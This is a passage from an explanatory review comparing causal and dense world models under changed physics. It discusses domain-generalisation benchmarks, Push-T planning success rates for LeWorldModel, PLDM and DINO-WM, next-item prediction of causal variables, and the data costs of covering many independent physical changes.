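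They also built an artificial example in which the relationship between the outcome and the supposedly non-causal features reverses, and the causal model performed better. But their formula computes the outcome from those features, which would make the features causes too. The example shows that unstable inputs are dangerous, whether or not they are causes.

The design of a benchmark may favour models with or without built-in causal structure. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a dataset can test causal methods only if its accidental correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

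Causal information can also guide a model without restricting its inputs so strictly. *CAFE* (2026) uses an estimated causal graph as a soft guide for building new features from tabular data, and it beat nine other methods on 14 of 15 datasets.

All this evidence comes from static tabular data. A world model that observes the complete state has less need for stand-ins such as X, but a robot with one camera often can't see friction or weight, so it may need stand-ins for them.

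### General-purpose models under changed physics

Perhaps a large model trained on enough data would learn the physics without special structure. Maes and colleagues have so far found little sign of this in their tests of pretrained world models. In the Push-T task, they changed colours as well as sizes and shapes, which affect how the block moves when the agent touches it. The table shows the percentage of successful plans for three models without causal graphs. One of them, DINO-WM, uses a large image encoder pretrained on other data.

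| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Size of the agent | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |

Most changes lowered success, but the last row makes it hard to attribute the drops to changed physics. Recolouring the block doesn't affect how it moves, yet it lowered LeWorldModel's success about as much as resizing the block did. DINO-WM's success fell little in several rows, but it was already low. The dense robot model that pushed a box with a hidden weight gives clearer evidence, because the box looked the same as before. That model had no zero-shot robustness to the weight but adapted well with a small correction.

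Sequence models that learn by predicting the next item, as language models do, may have a related weakness. *CausalNTP* (2026) trained such models on lists of variables with known causal relationships. With ordinary training, the models failed to learn to predict a variable from its causes, especially when many of its effects came before it in the list. Training only on lists that contained just the causes didn't solve the problem either. With a modified training recipe, the models came close to the lowest possible error as the amount of data grew, including on unfamiliar data. Next-item prediction alone may therefore not be enough, but changing the training data can partly make up for this.

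### What wide coverage costs

Defenders of causal models can accept most of these results and still dispute the conclusion. Ghosh's random actions are interventions, as Ghosh says, and the graph-free model did well because those interventions had already broken the link between the experts' intentions and their actions. Domain randomisation goes further, because the designer treats friction and weight as separate quantities and deliberately varies each one. Richens and Everitt's theorem also implies that a dense agent must have causal knowledge if it copes zero-shot with enough changes. On this view, the dense model gets its causal information from the data, and the dispute is over whether it also needs built-in causal structure.

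Covering the possible environments also takes much more training data when many things can change independently. If each of ten pucks can have one of five frictions, there are about 9.8 million combinations, but a model with a separate mechanism for each puck has only 50 sliding rules to learn. A dense network can generalise from a sample of the combinations, but the models of Nam and colleagues still had trouble recombining familiar parts, even though they received the true state.

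Random actions cannot replace varied physics. A million random pushes on one table show how that table behaves, but not what effect a felt pad would have. Random actions can also prevent the behaviour the model most needs to learn. In Ghosh's corridor task, agents that act at random rarely cooperate. Models trained with 99% random actions were poor at predicting near-expert agents, and rates of 25% to 50% worked best. Ghosh also advises against applying such randomness uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety system, because a real robot's mistakes can do damage.

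In a simulator, however, varied experience can be easy to generate. The driving policy that transferred from Boston to Singapore trained for a billion simulated steps. A dense network can also avoid most of the 9.8 million combinations without a learned graph, by applying the same rule to every puck.

Unanticipated changes, such as magnets glued to the pucks, are harder for both kinds of model, because neither a code for friction nor a fixed graph can represent the new force. A dense model that keeps training can still learn the force from data.
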